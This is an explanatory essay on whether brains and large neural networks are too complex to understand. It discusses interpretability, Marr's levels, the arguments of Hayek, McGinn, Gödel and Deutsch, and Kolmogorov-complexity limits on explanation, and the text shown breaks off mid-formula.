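# Are brains and neural networks too complex to understand?

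## What it would mean to understand a brain or a neural network

A human brain and a large artificial neural network each consist of an enormous number of small units that pass signals to one another. No one can yet explain in detail how these signals produce a sentence, a memory or a decision. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for well over a century, while interpretability, the research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs, is far younger. Some researchers and philosophers argue that such systems are too complex for anyone ever to explain fully. Others think they will become understandable once someone finds the right level of description, just as physicists learned to describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of molecule by molecule.

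Artificial networks are hard to understand even though researchers can measure them more completely than any brain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers can read out every internal number of a trained language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) and record what each component does on any prompt. Yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. Even its makers cannot say how it reaches most of its answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move atoms at will. It is not obvious how such knowledge would lead to an understanding of the whole.

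### Neurons, weights and sizes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells on its branches. When those signals add up to enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse down a fibre of its own. It meets other neurons at synapses, the contact points that pass signals on. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* also describes synapses as sites of storage, because their strength changes with use.

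Counts of these parts are less certain than their wide use suggests. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five elderly women's brains, gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. For the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 16 billion neurons and about 100 trillion spines, the tiny knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit. One pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron there, can form about 30,000 synapses.

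An artificial network borrows the outline of this arrangement and leaves out the biology. Each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from other units, multiplies each by a stored number (its weight), adds the products, and passes the total through a simple fixed rule f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is another stored number. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, and b is 0, the total is −2. A rule that turns negative totals into zero then makes the unit's output, called its activation, 0. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. Engineers call the weights and the other stored numbers "parameters".

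Engineers design a language model's training procedure and choose its data, but the procedure sets the weights. The weights start at random values. The model receives a snippet of text and guesses the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model writes fluently. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, in Quanta Magazine, compares the process to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

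The largest models that anyone may download have more than a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company put the full set online on 27 July 2026. Its model card lists 93 layers of units, with 104 billion parameters active at a time because each piece of text passes through only some of the model's parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger of its two models, with 49 billion active for any one word or fragment of a word. Reading K3's parameters at one per second, without sleep, would take a person nearly 89,000 years. The cortex has about 36 spines for each of those parameters, and the chemistry of a living synapse keeps changing, whereas a parameter is a single fixed number.

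Nobody can measure a brain as completely as an artificial network. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Neuroscientists therefore lack data as well as understanding. Artificial networks are a useful test case because interpretability researchers already have the data, so better instruments would not resolve whatever they still cannot explain.

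### Describing, predicting, controlling, explaining

Understanding a system can mean being able to describe, predict, control or explain it. A sealed pocket calculator that adds two numbers between 0 and 99 illustrates the differences. A log of the keys pressed and the totals shown describes the machine. Anyone who can add can predict its next total without knowing what is inside. Someone who finds by trial and error that shorting a certain wire turns the last digit to 0 can control the machine to some extent without knowing why this works. Explaining the totals requires finding out what the parts do.

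Suppose there are two such calculators. One adds as schoolchildren do, units first and then tens, with a part that carries the 1. The other looks up each answer in a stored table of all 10,000 possible sums. They give the same totals when intact, so predicting the totals correctly cannot show which calculator is which, but they fail differently when damaged. If the carrying part breaks, the first calculator gives 52 for 27 + 35 but still gives 56 for 21 + 35. The second has no carrying part, and damaging one entry in its table changes only that sum. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out what will happen in cases nobody has tried.

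A mechanistic explanation, as philosophers use the term, explains a behaviour by identifying the parts that produce it, what each part does and how the parts connect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a merely descriptive model, which captures a regularity but not its causes. They consider usefulness for intervention one of the main virtues of a mechanistic explanation. Such explanations are easiest to find when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

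An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it agrees with the system, and the two calculators show why matching outputs is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar distinction for brains between a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, and an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

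Researchers who study neural networks risk learning to control them without being able to explain them. By copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, researchers have located components where a model stores certain facts. Yet Quanta Magazine reports that they can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of the same thing by editing a different component. Changing a model's behavior is therefore weak evidence of having found the mechanism behind it. Conversely, switching a component off can make researchers underestimate its role, because other components sometimes take over its work.

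### Marr's three levels

Two people can each offer a correct explanation of the calculator and appear to disagree because they are answering different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr sorted such questions in 1982 into three levels of analysis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate for artificial networks:

- **Computational level:** what does the system compute, and why is that the appropriate thing to compute? For both calculators the answer is sums.
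- **Algorithmic level:** by what steps, and with what internal representation, does the system get from input to output? Here the answers differ: carrying in one case, lookup in the other.
- **Implementation level:** what physical material carries out the steps? It might be a chip, but an engineer could build either calculator out of gears.

For an artificial network, the implementation level consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips, and we understand it almost completely. The gaps in our understanding are at the algorithmic and computational levels. With brains, we don't yet fully understand even the implementation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question which biological details a faithful model would need, from individual proteins to glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons.

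Which of these levels matters depends on what the researcher wants to find out, and none of them has to hold the true explanation. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists find mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. A neuron's firing, for example, is a simple step in an account of a circuit, but it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane.

### Full explanation, and for whom

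An explanation of a system is full if one could derive from it everything the system does on every input. A partial explanation is correct for some behaviours, parts or conditions, but omits the rest or gets them wrong. Most scientific explanations are partial, so neuroscience could still discover a great deal even if someone proved that no full explanation of the brain can exist.

Barriers to explanation also come in two kinds. A barrier in principle is a limit that no amount of time, data, instruments or ingenuity would remove. A barrier in practice comes from present costs, tools or knowledge, and can change. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron with its connections fell from about $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. They estimate that storing images of a human brain at synaptic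 detail would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is an impractically large amount of data today, but it is only a barrier in practice. The claim that nobody could ever do something needs its own argument, beyond evidence that nobody can do it now.

Taken literally, the definition of a full explanation already covers a network's own weights, because anyone can use them to calculate the output for any input. But nobody regards the downloaded weights of K3 as an explanation of K3, because nobody understands them. Whether a full explanation is possible therefore depends on who must understand it.

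The strictest standard is understanding by one unaided person, which rules out the raw weights because reading them would take 89,000 years. A science can understand far more than one person, because its thousands of members divide the work, write down results and leave the long derivations to computers. No single engineer holds every part of an airliner in mind, yet few people conclude that airliners are beyond understanding. The most generous standard is understanding by any possible mind, whatever its memory and speed. The limits of human working memory could stop an unaided person without stopping a science, but only a barrier from logic, mathematics or physics could stop every possible mind.

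Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers mostly seek explanations for specialists, not for the general public. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on which concepts its user already has and what the user wants it for, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision than a crude correction does. They think the field rests on a conjecture they call the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns that carry over to cases outside its training data. They argue that if this conjecture is false, the project is intractable.

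### Three things "too complex" can mean

"Too complex" can mean at least three things. Even the shortest explanation might be too long for anyone to take in. Mathematicians measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or function. Or the system might be too slow to predict because it is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to run it. Or the explanation might take too much work to discover, even if it would be short and quick to use once found.

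Ordinary examples show that these are independent. A telephone directory is long and can't be shortened much, but finding a number in it takes seconds. A safe's four-digit combination is short, but a thief who doesn't know it may need up to 10,000 attempts to open the lock. An instruction can also be short but slow to carry out. One example is to square a number, divide by a certain huge number, keep the remainder, and repeat a billion times. Nobody knows a general shortcut that works without the factors of the huge number.

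An argument for one of these complaints therefore does not support the others. For example, a brain's principles may fit in a textbook even if nobody can predict its behavior faster than the brain produces it, and a network's mechanism may be simple even when finding it is infeasible.

### What neuroscientists say

Practising scientists blur many of these distinctions or draw them in different places. *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, collects answers from twelve people. The Centre describes them as leading neuroscientists, though one is a law professor. The answers appear under headings that range from "Never" to "Eventually!", which makes the twelve look more divided about the facts than they are.

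Botond Roska, Ehud Ahissar and Peter Dayan all expect partial explanations rather than a full one, but they differ over whether a partial explanation counts as understanding. Roska, who appears under "Never", allows that researchers may one day understand what neural circuits do, cell by cell, but says they would then have to dig into each gene and protein. Ahissar appears under "Eventually!", though he too says that full understanding will never come. He expects a practical understanding, good enough to help build robots or assist people with impaired speech. Dayan, who appears under a heading about definitions, puts the chance of a complete account with nothing left underspecified at "essentially zero", but he would count a piece of behaviour as understood once a coarse model predicted it well enough for his questions.

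Other contributors disagree about what would count as understanding. Arjun Bharioke denies that a replica of the brain would amount to understanding it; he wants to be able to look at a circuit and correctly guess what a neuron in it will do. Dileep George asks for artificial systems with human flexibility and common sense, and then for a detailed mapping of those systems onto the brain's microcircuits. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos wonders whether people can fully understand anything they did not make. People made language models and cannot explain them, so making a thing is evidently not sufficient for understanding it, and George's additional demand for a mapping looks wise. This example does not settle whether making a thing is necessary for understanding it, as Guillamón Vivancos suspects.

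Ahissar also objects to Marr. He argues that brains evolved by surviving and nobody gave them tasks, so asking what task a brain is solving is misleading. Emily Murphy, the law professor, first wants to know what the understanding is for. Medicine understands the brain stem well enough to define death by the loss of its functions, but people are still working out what the question of consciousness is about. She doubts that any single human brain could understand something so complex, and asks how people could express their shared knowledge in a form anyone could grasp.

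The twelve short remarks are better evidence about how people use the word "understand" than about the brain, and few of them argue that understanding the brain is impossible in principle. Pieter Goltstein recalls one such argument from philosophers, that a system cannot fully describe itself within itself.

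## Whether a mind can understand something as complex as itself

The argument that Goltstein recalls is best known as a joke that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". In *Modern Adage*, written for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2016) reports that the earliest printed version he found is a chapter epigraph in George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh credited the saying to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to around 1938 in a footnote. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson, and Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists Pat Bahn and Ian Stewart as other possible sources.

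Some people credit the wrong Emerson Pugh. Smith's *Comments on AI Quotes* attributes the saying to Emerson W. Pugh, who worked for decades at IBM. He went straight from college to a doctorate and joined IBM in 1957, so he was probably a child in 1938. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Emerson W. Pugh*, he recalls that his father taught physics at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh. Emerson M. Pugh was a physicist, so he may well have been that professor. Crediting Emerson M. Pugh is reasonable, though the attribution rests on a son's memory of a remark made nearly forty years earlier.

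The saying depends on the assumption that no brain, however complex, can understand something as complex as itself. That might be true, but the saying gives no reason to believe it. As brains become more complex, the complexity of what they can understand might grow faster than their own, in which case brains above a certain complexity could understand themselves.

### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), tried to supply the missing reason. He distinguished his "absolute limit" from practical ones, such as our inability to predict the shape of a particular ocean wave even with a complete theory of waves. His argument has four steps:

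1. To explain something is to classify it. The brain builds a model of an event out of classes it already has, and the model shows what the outcome depends on and how it would change if the elements changed.
2. Anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.
3. A brain is not more complex than itself.
4. Therefore no brain can fully explain itself, or any other brain as complex as itself.

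The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Hayek defends by counting. He measures an object's complexity by the number of properties used to sort it, and the classifier's complexity by the number of kinds of object it can tell apart. An object with ten yes-or-no properties has a complexity of 10, but a machine that responds differently to every combination must distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds. Similarly, a machine that sorts objects by length must respond to many lengths, although each object has only one. Hayek thinks explaining demands even more than sorting, because a model must also represent how each element would behave in other situations. His argument allows that a more complex brain could explain ours, though that brain could not explain itself.

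He also argues that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would lead to an infinite regress, because it would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of the new one, and so on forever. He concludes that the idea of the mind explaining itself is "a logical contradiction".

Hayek believed that people could understand the brain in part, through an "explanation of the principle", an account of how things of a certain kind work that does not predict the details of any one of them. Most of us can explain a clock this way. We know how a mechanism can turn the hands at a steady speed, but we could not say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before someone builds it. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015) shows that Hayek's own explanation of the principle of purposive behaviour relied on negative feedback, the process by which a thermostat corrects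 a room's temperature.

Hayek also conceded that people who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do. His absolute limit therefore applies only when the brain itself has to do the explaining.

### Testing the premises

Hayek's classifier looks more complex than the objects it classifies only because he counts the properties of one object but all the settings the machine can take. Suppose a device has ten switches, each of which registers one yes-or-no property. The switches have 1,024 possible combined settings, so the device can distinguish all 1,024 kinds of object. If we count parts or properties, the device and the object both score 10, and if we count possible combinations, both score 1,024.

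One of his own examples shows the problem. He claims that nobody could use a calculating machine to work out how many different operations it can perform. If its display stops at 999,999,999, there are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that figure alone. Counting the pairs for every total the display can show gives exactly 500,000,000 squared, an eighteen-digit number that will not fit on it. But anyone can find that number by squaring 5 on the machine and keeping track of the zeros on paper.

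One can defend the weaker claim that a brain cannot hold a complete, uncompressed record of its own state in one part of itself. This is because a memory made of N switches cannot use only some of them to record the settings of all N, whatever those settings are, since fewer switches have fewer possible settings. This limit rules out one kind of perfect self-monitoring, but it does not stop anyone from learning how brains work or from storing the record in a computer outside the brain.

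The regress fails for a different reason, which a short instruction can demonstrate:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. The instruction doesn't need to contain an infinite series of copies of itself, because the quoted words serve both as the text to copy and as the description of the instruction that copies it. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved more generally that, for any computation that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that computation on its own text.

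A program that prints its own source code shows that a system can contain a complete description of itself without contradiction. It does not show that any mind can understand itself, because the program does not understand what it prints, and the source code contains much less information than the momentary state of the computer running it.

Explanations may also leave out detail, as Hayek himself insisted. The explainer then needs room only for the model, which can be far simpler than the object, though how much it can omit and still be true is a separate problem. Hayek argued that we can't explain the mind piece by piece either, because each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so explaining one would require explaining them all. But this follows only if distant relations affect an event enough to make an account that ignores them wrong, and we need experiments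 to find out whether they do.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would apply only to a brain working alone. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out in *The end of science?* that no scientist could model the climate in their head, and that probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, although physicists collectively do. A community of brains is more complex than one brain, so even by Hayek's standard the community could explain a single brain, although it could not fully explain itself. The neuroscientists Tognoli and Kelso, quoted in Discover magazine, similarly hope that an "army of brains" may come closer to an answer where one brain fails.

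Hayek's premise also gives no reason to think that today's artificial networks are too complex for us to understand. The human cortex has many more dendritic spines than Kimi K3 has parameters. By that crude count the brain is more complex than K3, and Hayek's argument does not rule out a person explaining K3. Nobody can explain it, so the difficulty must have some other source.

### McGinn and cognitive closure

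The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed another kind of barrier in 1989. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if that type of mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A dog is cognitively closed to prime numbers, however long it lives. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness, because we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from forming the concept. He thinks this property is natural, and that a mind with a different structure might understand it easily.

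McGinn's reason is a conjecture about human thought that he calls CALM, short for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". Boudry and colleagues explain it as the idea that people understand a thing by breaking it into basic elements and finding the laws by which those elements interact. McGinn denies that anyone could use this method to understand how brain components produce conscious states.

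McGinn's argument doesn't depend on the number of components. If a worm with a few hundred neurons were conscious, it would pose the same problem as a person. But an artificial network is made of simple elements that interact by known rules, so a CALM mind ought to be able to analyse its behaviour, although the network may still be too big.

If McGinn is right, scientists could still discover how the brain stores a memory or controls a hand. They might even be able to derive everything a person says and does, which would be a full explanation in the sense used here, but they would not know why any experience accompanies it.

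McGinn's evidence for closure is not strong either. Boudry and colleagues distinguish between being unable to form a correct theory and being unable to grasp intuitively what it describes. Mathematicians can calculate the edges, faces and symmetries of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but they probably cannot visualise it as they can a cube. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions and still baffles physicists. McGinn appeals to the confusion people feel when they think about mind and brain, but that confusion does not rule out eventually having the right theory.

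Other philosophers have defended more general limits. Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that there are things an evolved brain cannot understand, and Jerry Fodor argued that any finite cognitive system must be unequipped to think some thoughts. Both could be right even if we can understand how the brain works. Showing that we can't would require an argument about brains in particular, like the one McGinn tried to give about consciousness.

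### What Gödel's theorem implies

Hayek likened his conclusion to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and people still cite the theorem as proof that no mind can understand itself. The modern form of the theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Every such system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's second theorem is that, under slightly stronger conditions, such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

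These are limits on proof, and they do not prevent a system from describing itself. Gödel's proof even depends on self-description. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turned statements about the system into statements of arithmetic that the system could express. The system can describe its own rules completely, but it cannot use them to prove that they will never lead to a contradiction. Another system with different assumptions may be able to prove this, and Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof for ordinary arithmetic in 1936.

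Applying the theorem to a person means assuming that the person's beliefs are the theorems of a single consistent formal system, which is doubtful because people contradict themselves. A mathematician for whom this assumption was true could read a printout of the program that generates her mathematical beliefs and follow every line. If the theorem applies, she could not prove from those beliefs that the program is consistent. This would be a gap in her self-knowledge, but a neuroscientist who wants to know how she recognises faces does not need that proof.

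### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite view from Hayek. He thinks people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being could understand. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes his prediction that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", and he includes consciousness among those things.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch bases his case on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and enough time and memory. A computer that reaches this threshold can carry out every computation that any computer can. Users of ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, programmed it to forecast the weather, although it was not designed for that. Deutsch argues that human thought has reached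 a similar threshold. If all physical processes are computable, then so is the reasoning of a much more complex brain, and people could in principle follow it one step at a time. That brain would have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own with paper and machines. No idea would then be beyond people in the way that prime numbers are beyond a dog.

The astronomer Martin Rees objects that computing something is not the same as grasping it. His example, in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that a computer can draw from a very simple algorithm. Nobody could picture the shape from the algorithm alone. The example is weak because it mainly shows a limit of visual imagination. Mathematicians have drawn the set with computers and proved a good deal about it, including that it is all in one piece.

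The objection is stronger for a network such as K3. A person doing one multiplication per second, using only the parameters active at a time, would need about 3,300 years to work out its next piece of text by hand. They would then know what K3 was going to write without understanding why.

Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a computation, so people could also carry out whatever computation amounts to understanding K3. But someone could do that on paper, symbol by symbol, and learn nothing from it. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people can break any explanation into pieces they can think with, and Turing's result does not establish this. The result does imply that, if brains are computable, no superior brain could perform a computation that people with enough time and equipment could not. That removes one reason for believing in a barrier in principle, but it doesn't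 show how long understanding would take.

Boudry and colleagues argue more modestly that people can keep inventing tools for thinking and combining them in new ways, so anyone who declares a problem permanently insoluble should show that no possible combination would help. This is hard to show, since nobody can survey tools that do not exist yet. If pessimists cannot show it, their claim remains unproven, but that does not prove Deutsch's claim. Boudry and colleagues think progress is more likely to become slower and more expensive than to stop suddenly.

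### Would we recognise the answer?

If understanding can be spread over many people and machines, scientists might one day have a complete account of the brain and not realise it. Yarkoni takes this possibility seriously in a 2018 essay, *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* He supposes that neuroscientists know a thousandth of all there is to know about the brain. If their knowledge grew by just 3.5 per cent a year, they would know all of it in 200 years, which he finds quite believable. But he doubts that any individual neuroscientist would then claim to understand the brain, because nobody could absorb all that knowledge. Researchers would keep asking questions that their field had already answered, because they could not hold the answers in their heads in the right form.

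Yarkoni thinks this is already happening with the default mode network, a group of brain regions that tend to become more active when people are free to think about whatever they like. Most researchers who study the network would say that nobody knows what it does. Yet its activity also rises when people remember their past, imagine the future or think about themselves, all of which they tend to do at rest. Yarkoni believes this description is about as good an answer as the question allows. He suspects the network has no single function, and that many separate lower-level causes, such as the shapes of its neurons and their connections, produce what looks like one coherent system.

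Yarkoni may be too quick to call this an answer. A list of mental activities that accompany the default mode network's activity describes the network but doesn't identify a mechanism, and he agrees that nobody has a satisfying computational account. He argues that none can exist at the level of the whole network, and compares the case to general intelligence. Scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, which suggests a single underlying ability, but many independent causes could produce the same pattern if most tests draw on several of them. A coherent pattern therefore need not have a single cause, but the default mode network may still have one.

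The essay also includes an imagined conversation in the 23rd century between a human neuroscientist, Dan, and an artificial intelligence called D'ANN. D'ANN explains how her network grows new parts, what limits its energy use and how its environment shapes it. Dan keeps asking for the core principle. D'ANN replies that there are no core principles of the kind he wants, and that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to follow the real explanation. She offers him a very poor approximation, which would begin with six or seven years of special mathematics.

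Dan's disappointment is poor evidence that D'ANN has left something out, just as a flash of insight would have been poor evidence that her explanation was correct. A better test, the one that separated the two pocket calculators, is whether people can use the explanation to predict what will happen when a part fails in a way that nobody has tried. A research group might pass this test repeatedly with an explanation that exists only in its computers and its members' combined knowledge, and Dan would probably still complain that nobody in the group understood the brain.

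## Whether a short explanation can be true to a large network

D'ANN warned Dan that the real explanation would not fit in his head. People similarly complain that any account of a large artificial network must leave something out if it is short enough to read. One mathematical version of this complaint is certainly true. How much it matters for a real network depends on how short a complete account of that network could be, which nobody knows.

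### Counting descriptions

In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function g on a fixed general-purpose computer U is the length of its shortest program p:

K(g) = min { length of p : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

The program has to be right on every input, so K(g) is the length of the shortest full explanation if the reader is a computer. The choice of programming language makes little difference to this length. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the standard reason: a program written for one machine will run on another with a translator whose length doesn't depend on the program.

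Most functions have no short program, and we can prove this by counting. Suppose a machine takes a patient's answers to twenty yes-or-no questions and outputs "treat" or "don't treat". There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the questionnaire, so a table of the machine's outputs takes 1,048,576 bits. Any such table is possible, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 different machines.

There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, so just under 2 to the power 1,048,566 programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits. Fewer than one in 10 to the power 3,000 has a description that saves more than 1 per cent.

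Allowing a few mistakes helps surprisingly little. If a description may be wrong on 1 per cent of the questionnaires, it can stand in for every function that differs from it on 10,485 inputs or fewer. There are about 2 to the power 84,700 of these. Covering all the functions therefore takes at least 2 to the power 963,900 descriptions or so, and most functions still need about 964,000 bits. The general formula for the share of the table saved, when a share p of the answers may be wrong, is

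H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.08, a saving of 8 per cent.

These figures apply to a typical function, whose table looks like a series of coin tosses. A machine could instead reply "treat" whenever the patient has answered yes to an odd number of questions, a function that mathematicians call parity. Its table is as long as any other, half the entries are "treat", and changing any one answer reverses the reply. Yet one line describes the machine without exceptions, so a system can depend on every detail of its input and still have a very short full explanation.

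No program can calculate the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary table or weight file, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, another program could use it to go through all possible tables in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a limit set far above that second program's total length. The second program would then be a description of the table that is shorter than the table's shortest description, which is a contradiction. So finding a 1,000-bit description of a function proves that its complexity is at most about 1,000 bits, but failing to find one doesn't prove that its complexity is higher.

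### Go, balloons and the genome

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that a system with human-like abilities is unlikely to have a compact description. They begin with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge at a glance how good a position is. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because Go has a long tail of useful rules, so a player who had learned any small number of them would still gain a lot from the rest.

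This example depends on the words "at a glance". A short program could play Go perfectly. It would contain the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. Go is therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure, even though no computer could ever finish running the program. Nobody can write a short account of good play that also works in a reasonable time.

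Their other example, knowledge of balloons, is more convincing because unlimited computing time would not produce it. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work these facts out from first principles, and we are surely not born with them. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that we know perhaps megabytes about each and certainly more than a few bytes. The total would be 30 gigabytes at a megabyte per category, or 300 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel, at ten bytes. This range is too wide to be a useful measurement, but even the low figure is far more than a page.

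Our genes can hold far less information than the brain connections that change as we learn. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Two bits are enough to specify each pair, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, according to *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Recording even one bit per connection would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Using ten numbers per connection, the textbook estimates about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times its guess of 125 million bits for the genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because human brains also depend on the genes we share with chimpanzees. The 70 quadrillion bits are about 12 million times the capacity of the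 whole genome.

Either way, our genes cannot list every connection in our brains. They can only supply a way to grow a brain and a way for it to learn, and experience and chance must supply the rest. According to the textbook, the genetic part is manageable. At about one bit per letter of English text, 125 million bits correspond to 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. One person might never understand all of it, but a group of specialists could.

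Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers can hope to understand how a brain or network learns, even where spelling out what it has learned is hopeless. Papers that introduce successful networks already take this approach. They explain in a few equations how the units are arranged, how the training procedure measures errors and how it corrects the weights, and they point to the data for everything else. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to do the same. They doubt that anyone will find a compact description like the ones physicists have for gases, but they allow that someone may one day invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or prove that none can exist.

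Their argument gives good reason to believe that a full explanation of a knowledgeable system must be long, because it has to include what the system knows. It doesn't support their further suggestion that nobody can communicate learned information of this kind in a way that others would understand. Each fact about balloons is easy to communicate, and encyclopedias contain millions of facts that nobody could derive from one another. If a network stored each fact in a separate, labelled place, its full explanation would be enormous but still readable. Real networks are hard to read because they don't store facts so tidily, and they would still be hard to read if they knew only a tenth as much.

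### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao states the conflict between brevity and accuracy as the Complexity Gap Theorem, which treats a model f and its explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs. If K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a certain constant, f and g must disagree on at least one input.

To prove this, suppose that g agreed with f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. So K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

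All of this follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, without any facts about networks, so it is equally true of a thermostat. For a fixed computer even the constant is unnecessary, since K(f) is by definition the length of the shortest program that computes f. The theorem guarantees only that an explanation that is too short will disagree with the model on at least one input. An explanation a billion times shorter than the model might fail on a single prompt that nobody will ever type, or on half of all prompts, and the theorem does not distinguish between these cases. Nobody knows K(f) for any large network, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate a minimum length for a particular one.

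Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The gap theorem does not establish this, because one wrong answer in a trillion counts as an error but is negligible for most purposes.

For random functions, Rao makes the much stronger claim that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because one could describe the twenty-question machine by listing the correct replies to half the questionnaires and giving all the others whichever reply is correct for most of them. This description needs about half as many bits as the table and is wrong on at most a quarter of the questionnaires.

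Rao also calculates how long it would take to explain a smooth function, one whose output changes only gradually, by dividing the inputs into a grid and giving one value for each cell. With ten divisions per input, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells and a function of twenty needs 10²⁰. But other descriptions of the same function may be far shorter. Adding up twenty numbers, for example, is a smooth function that takes one line to describe.

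### Suzuki and Wang's four conditions

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a more ambitious theorem that also accounts for how well a system performs. They call it a quadrilemma because a system and its explanation cannot meet all four conditions at once: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

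One way to avoid defining "interpretable" is to require only that an explanation be short, because nobody can understand an explanation they can't finish reading. A person reading day and night at an average speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has 28 billion bits even if engineers compress each parameter to four bits.

The theorem is an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, for any input x and output y,

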